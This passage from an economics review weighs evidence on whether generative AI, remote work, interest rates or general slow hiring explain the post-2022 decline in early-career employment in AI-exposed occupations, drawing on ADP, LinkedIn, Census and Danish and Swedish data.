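Suppose a junior's output just covers wages and supervision, and a senior's value to the firm, V(S), is 100. Suppose also that juniors become seniors at a rate λ of 0.25, and that the discount rate r and the rate δ at which juniors leave add up to 0.25. The junior is then worth λV(S) / (r + δ + λ) = 25 / 0.5 = 50, all of it from the chance of becoming a senior. If remote work slows learning and λ falls to 0.15, the junior is worth 15 / 0.4 = 37.5, and the firm has less reason to hire one.

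Lambert and Schindler compared AI and remote work as explanations for the decline in the junior share of new hires. They used data on 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job ads in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, and measured how the junior share changed with each occupation's exposure to AI and to remote work. Each exposure predicted a similar decline by itself. When they included both, the association with remote work remained and most of the association with AI disappeared.

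Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same regression on ADP data and got the opposite result. The table shows how many percentage points the junior share of new hires changes for each standard deviation of exposure.

| Data | AI alone | AI with remote work included | Remote work alone | Remote work with AI included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Schindler, 2023–2025 compared with earlier years | −1.34 | −0.41 | −1.69 | −1.42 |
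| ADP, 2025 compared with 2019 | −1.06 | −1.52 | −0.32 | +0.59 |

In an appendix, "Canaries in the Coal Mine" attributes the conflict to differences between the samples. A footnote gives another possible reason. Lambert and Schindler define a junior hire by the seniority of the position, while the ADP version uses the worker's age, so a 24-year-old hired into a mid-level job counts as junior only in the ADP version.

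The ADP result also has a pre-trend. With both measures included, the AI estimate relative to 2019 is −0.59 for 2018 and −0.64 for 2022, which was almost over when ChatGPT appeared. The decline by 2025 would be about 0.9 points if measured from 2018, instead of 1.5 from 2019.

Lambert and Schindler also compared firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work, and found that junior hiring fell 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points more at those that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–2022. But they had no similar measure of which firms adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms with remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI, so some of this difference could be due to AI.

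Timing is also a problem for this explanation. Remote work spread in 2020, but Lambert and Schindler date the clear break in junior hiring to late 2022. They suggest that firms changed their hiring only after emergency remote work arrangements had become permanent.

Their findings also fit poorly with the interest-rate account. They found that the share of job ads open to people with three years' experience or less fell more in occupations suited to remote work, which are mostly the AI-exposed ones. Iscenko and Curto Millet, also using Lightcast ads, found that junior and senior ads in exposed occupations fell together. The two pairs define junior jobs differently. The first uses the years of experience required, while Iscenko and Curto Millet use Lightcast's seniority labels.

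Remote work and AI may be linked causes. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior office jobs into tasks that people could hand over by computer, which made them easier for AI to do. If so, a regression that divides the decline between remote work and AI would not capture how they worked together.

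### Shocks to individual firms

Occupation controls do not remove shocks to individual firms, so the 2025 headlines used within-firm estimates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised their occupation codes and extended the data to June 2026, the estimate for the most exposed quintile fell by more than half. The table gives the change in early-career employment relative to the first quintile, in log points, with p-values in parentheses.

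| Data and choice of firms | Fourth quintile | Fifth quintile |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 release, original filters | −10.5 (0.02) | −11.7 (0.02) |
| Revised data to June 2026, original filters | −12.8 (0.02) | −5.3 (0.26) |
| Revised data to June 2026, loosest filters | −11.3 (0.003) | −6.8 (0.03) |

The loosest filters, unlike the original ones, require only one worker in each firm-month and each firm-quintile, which brings in many smaller firms and makes the estimates more precise. Two intermediate sets of filters give estimates of −6 to −7 log points for the fifth quintile and −11 to −12 for the fourth.

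The estimates still point to a decline in both quintiles. But the revised data do not support the 2025 headline figure for the fifth quintile, even though the simpler employment gap had widened in the meantime. If AI exposure drove the decline, one would also expect employment to fall furthest in the fifth quintile, which is the most exposed, but these estimates show a larger fall in the fourth. The 2026 headline figure combines the two quintiles, so it does not depend on which fell more.

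These regressions could also miss part of AI's effect. If AI allowed a firm to cut junior staff by the same proportion in every exposure quintile, or drew away the firm's customers, the firm-by-month effect would absorb the job losses. The smaller within-firm estimates therefore do not show that other causes explain all of the remaining gap.

### Slow hiring across the economy

The broadest rival explanation is that firms across the job market were keeping their staff but hiring few new people. Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell described this in September 2025 as a "low-firing, low-hiring environment", according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Effects of a “Low-Fire, Low-Hire” Economy on Workers* (2026).

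William Rodgers and Alice Kassens develop this explanation in the St. Louis Fed's *It’s (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026). People with jobs are fairly safe in such a market, while young people looking for a first job depend on new openings. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18–24-year-olds in work fell 2.2 percentage points, while the share of 25–64-year-olds in work rose slightly. Rodgers and Kassens date the slowdown from April 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so their argument does not depend on the decline having started before that release.

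Slow hiring explains why young workers did worse than older ones. To explain the employment gap, it must also have affected young workers in exposed occupations more than those in other jobs. Job ads for exposed occupations fell early, which suggests it may have. But a general slowdown would not obviously explain the link between the gap and the use of Claude to automate tasks.

Rodgers and Kassens do not rule out AI either. In the St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026), they estimate how much five factors contributed to the fall since April 2023 in the share of 18–24-year-olds in work. Fewer job openings contributed most, but growing demand for AI skills accounted for about 45% of the fall. They measured this demand by counting job ads that list skills such as machine learning, so the figure reflects what employers want from applicants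 and does not show that AI replaced workers.

The percentages are rough. The share of recent college graduates with jobs fell 3.2 points, but the five factors together predict a fall of only about 1.1. In the model, shrinking manufacturing employment also raises graduates' employment by 2.2 points, which is hard to interpret as cause and effect.

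## Whether other data show the same pattern

The ADP sample is a fixed set of mostly large employers. The employment gap might be wider in this sample than in the country as a whole, and young people whom ADP's clients did not hire may have found similar jobs elsewhere. Household surveys and government employment records can be used to check the size of the gap. Other studies address the cause more directly by comparing employers that use AI with employers that don't.

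### National surveys

The Current Population Survey is too small for this comparison because it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22–25 each month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used the American Community Survey, a much larger annual survey by the Census Bureau, which had data up to 2024.

In that survey, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile grew 2.2 percentage points less than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more, so it includes no difference but excludes the 13.2-point difference in the ADP sample over the same period. Limiting the survey to full-time civilian employees, the kind of worker in the ADP sample, changes the estimate only slightly, to 1.9 points.

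The table shows the same comparison within five broad sectors. The differences are in percentage points, and a negative number means the most exposed quintile grew less.

| Sector | Share of early-career jobs: survey | Share: ADP | Difference: survey (95% interval) | Difference: ADP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and financial services | 21.5% | 34.0% | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) | −23.1 |
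| Goods-producing | 19.5% | 22.9% | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 20.8% | 18.1% | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% | 15.5% | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% | 9.6% | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) | −8.0 |

The survey results closely match the ADP results for professional, information and financial services, which employ many of the office workers at the center of the debate. In the survey, early-career employment in this sector rose 13% in the least exposed quintile of jobs and fell 8% in the most exposed. In the ADP sample, it rose 17% and fell 6%. In both, most of the difference comes from growth in the least exposed jobs.

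The survey and the ADP sample differ most in education, health and public administration. In the survey, early-career employment in these sectors fell 12% in the least exposed quintile and rose 13% in the most exposed. In the ADP sample, it rose 15% in the least exposed quintile and 7% in the most exposed.

ADP's clients are concentrated in the sector with the largest relative decline, but this explains little of the mismatch. The average of the five ADP differences is about −12.6 points when weighted by ADP's employment shares and about −10.9 when weighted by the survey's. Most of the mismatch comes from different trends within the same sectors. One possible reason is that young workers moved to firms outside the ADP sample, such as start-ups.

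Another possible reason is a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Each respondent's weight is the number of people they represent, and the Bureau adjusts these weights to match its population estimates. If the average weight of a group falls by 10% and the number of respondents with jobs stays the same, the group's estimated employment falls by 10% without any change in the labor market. The Bureau substantially revised its population estimates for 2024, mainly because it had improved its estimates of international migration. The Stanford comparison uses totals, although the Bureau advises users to compare percentages and rates across years where possible.

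The revision most affected people who are not the householder, such as young adults living with their parents. They make up 73% of young workers in the least exposed quintile and 62% in the most exposed, and average weights fell further in the least exposed jobs. The published weights may therefore understate growth in those jobs and make the difference between the quintiles look too small.

As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without weights. This increased the overall difference from 2.2 to 4.7 points and reduced the positive difference in education, health and public administration from 24.5 to 11.2 points. But unweighted counts also change with who receives the survey and who answers it. Even with unweighted counts, about nine points of the mismatch with ADP remain when the sample includes only full-time civilian employees. The survey supports the size of the ADP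 finding in white-collar industries but not across the economy.

### Graduate unemployment in summer 2026

If employers are hiring fewer beginners, more recent graduates might be unemployed. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for such an increase in the Current Population Survey. They studied 22–25-year-olds whose highest qualification is a bachelor's degree and who are no longer studying. They focused on June, July and August, when new graduates start looking for work and unemployment in this group is normally nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. They also thought 2026 might be the first year workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to show.

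Unemployment among young graduates in summer 2026 did not jump compared with the previous four years, and it did not rise significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without a degree. The official rate generally counts only people who have looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu added graduates who want a job but are not searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

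These results do not contradict the ADP finding, because an occupation can lose young workers without unemployment rising. If 20 graduates who would normally have become software developers take jobs in less exposed occupations instead, unemployment stays the same. But employment falls in the more exposed occupations and rises in the less exposed ones, so the gap between them widens. Such moves may account for much of the gap in the ADP sample, where total early-career employment barely fell.

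Some graduates may also leave the labor force or go back to university, and Fairlie and Wu exclude students. Atkinson and Yamco, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers. The decline came mainly from fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, not from layoffs or from unemployed people struggling to find work. A student who now delays looking for a job instead of going directly into one does not count as unemployed.

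Three of the four earlier summers that Fairlie and Wu compared with 2026 came after ChatGPT's release, so their baseline would already include part of any gradual decline. Their results are good evidence against a sudden rise in graduate unemployment in 2026, but weaker evidence about what happened between 2022 and 2025. They also found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was related to the availability of remote work in an occupation, as Lambert and Schindler's explanation would predict.

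### Government employment records

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a Census Bureau working paper, provides the closest match to the ADP finding in government data. Tucker used the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which the Bureau compiles from records linking employers to their employees. Unlike the ADP data, these indicators are not limited to one payroll company's clients. They are organized by industry rather than occupation, so Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state by AI exposure.

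After statistical adjustment, employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of these combinations fell 12% in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries remained stable. As in the ADP sample, the decline came mainly from fewer hires. The link with AI exposure appeared within most sectors.

The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the rate can recover without the lost jobs coming back. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 40 a year, its rate is 40%. If it later has 88 young workers and hires 35, its rate is still about 40%.

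Tucker's 12% is close to the Stanford study's original 13%, but the two figures measure different things. Tucker's age group is a year narrower, and Tucker groups workers by industry, which includes people in unexposed occupations, such as security guards at a bank. The findings match in the direction of the change, the approximate age group and the role of hiring.

The timing of the fall in hires is harder to interpret. Hires began to fall immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few employers could have reorganized their work around the technology. Some of Tucker's estimates also suggest that trends had changed earlier, around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons. However, a slow trend from the pandemic would not explain why hiring for newly added jobs and hiring to replace people who had left both dropped abruptly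 at the time of the release, compared with hiring of older workers in the same industries.

Tucker also tested the interest-rate explanation and found that industries with high AI exposure were not, on average, especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. This is evidence against Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument that exposed workers are concentrated in rate-sensitive industries. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could account for at most a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment up to mid-2025.

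### Firms that adopt AI

If AI is reducing the hiring of beginners, the decline should normally be larger at employers that use AI. The Stanford researchers cannot make this comparison with ADP's anonymized records. Two other teams have made it using other data and got opposite results.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used LinkedIn profiles and job ads to study about 281,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", their term for someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work or runs it there. To find these ads, they searched for keywords and then had a language model judge whether each job fitted the description. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had advertised such a job. These were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs in the data.

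Junior employment followed parallel trends at adopters and other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters by about 9% relative to other firms after six quarters, while senior employment showed no break in trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger got a similar figure when they compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm, which removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally. Between late 2022 and early 2025, junior employment at adopters also fell about 7% more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. The main cause was again slower hiring, and juniors at adopters became less likely to leave.

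The job ads provide evidence on how AI might have had this effect. After 2023, tasks that AI can do became less common in adopters' ads for junior jobs, with no similar change in their ads for senior jobs. General caution about hiring would reduce the number of junior ads but would not obviously change the tasks in them.

However, adopters are larger than the average firm, and a company that recruits AI specialists may already have been planning to spend less on junior staff. Hosseini and Lichtinger allowed for different trends among junior and senior workers in each industry, and found no sign that junior employment at adopters was more sensitive to interest rates. These checks cannot rule out a cause that affects only junior jobs at adopters, such as a correction after they hired too many graduates during the pandemic.

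The decline also began in the first quarter of 2023, earlier than one would expect from automation. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling jobs they expected AI to do soon. If those expectations were too high, the decline could prove temporary. When Hosseini and Lichtinger instead counted from each firm's first ad for an integrator, junior employment started to fall about two quarters after the ad and was 8% lower after eight quarters, which fits better with adoption as the cause.

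Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found the opposite in Denmark. They surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support specialists. In late 2024, 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces reported whether they used AI chatbots and whether their employer encouraged this, supplied a company chatbot or offered training. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the answers to government records of jobs, hours and earnings up to December 2024.

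Researchers using data from outside the United States found the same decline in early-career employment in AI-exposed occupations, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for it. Employment, hiring and departures changed no differently there than at other workplaces, including among early-career workers. This was true even where employers also provided chatbots and training. The estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest effects.

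This is the strongest evidence against the idea that firms are replacing beginners as they adopt AI. It is weaker evidence about AI's total effect, because the study compares workplaces that used AI more with workplaces that used it less. Even where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work, and 7% did so every day. Where employers encouraged use, provided company chatbots and offered training, the figures were 93% and 28%.

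The comparison would also miss effects that reach all employers. For example, a firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects to adopt AI, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that already has. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that spillovers between firms are small, since adopters would affect other firms only if the adopters' own employment or pay had changed. That argument does not cover firms that freeze hiring before they adopt AI, and Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such freezes would bias their estimates towards zero.

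The two studies may disagree partly because they define adoption differently. Hosseini and Lichtinger pick out the few firms that recruit specialists to change how the firm works, while most Danish employers in the exposed occupations had some kind of chatbot initiative. Encouraging staff to use a chatbot may not change how many juniors a firm needs, even if a larger reorganization would. The Danish data also end in 2024, before much of the widening in the ADP sample.

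### US states with heavy AI use

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of early-career workers in AI-exposed jobs fell most in the states where Claude was used most heavily. This alone does not show whether those workers did worse than other young people in the same states.

In their figures for US regions, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile fell about 21% in the West and 13% in the Northeast. Employment in the least exposed quintile grew more in the Northeast, so the difference between the two quintiles was about 26 points in both regions. Looking only at the most exposed quintile would therefore make the West seem to have done much worse. The difference was smaller in the South, at 16 points, and the Midwest, at 14.

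The data on Claude use also come from a February 2026 release, long after the decline began, and describe individuals rather than employers. The comparison between states is therefore weaker evidence about AI's effect than either study of firms that adopted AI.

### Sweden and the United Kingdom

Swedish records cover the whole population, which avoids the main weakness of the ADP sample. Researchers writing in ProMarket combined these records with 4.6 million job ads. They attribute the overall fall in hiring demand to monetary policy and conclude that generative AI is changing who gets hired but not reducing total employment. The Stanford study also found no widespread job loss. The change in who gets hired is compatible with a shift away from beginners, and AI could have this separate effect even if interest rates caused the fall in job ads.

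Researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed jobs in Britain similar to those in the United States, according to an overview from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute. A similar pattern in several countries makes a purely American cause, such as the 2022 change in the tax treatment of software development, less likely to be the main explanation. It does not distinguish AI from causes those countries share, including the pandemic, remote work and higher interest rates.

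### ADP figures since August 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's monthly dashboard extends the ADP results beyond the August paper. In the October 2026 update, the lab reported that the decline in early-career jobs exposed to AI was deepening, and it found muted evidence of a similar pattern among workers up to age 34. The dashboard also uses ADP data, so it is not an independent replication.

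The table shows the dashboard's figures for yearly changes in early-career employment among women and men, both recently and on average since ChatGPT's release.

| Group | Yearly average since November 2022 | Latest year reported |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed quintile | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed quintile | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed quintile | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Men, least exposed quintile | +2.7% | +1.1% |

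Employment in the most exposed quintile of jobs fell faster in the latest year than before, but growth in the least exposed quintile dropped by more, so the gap in annual growth shrank from 5.8 percentage points to 1.8 among women and from 5.2 to 4.2 among men. The least exposed quintile is small, so one year's change there may not last. If it does, general weakness in the market for young workers would explain more of the recent decline than AI exposure does.
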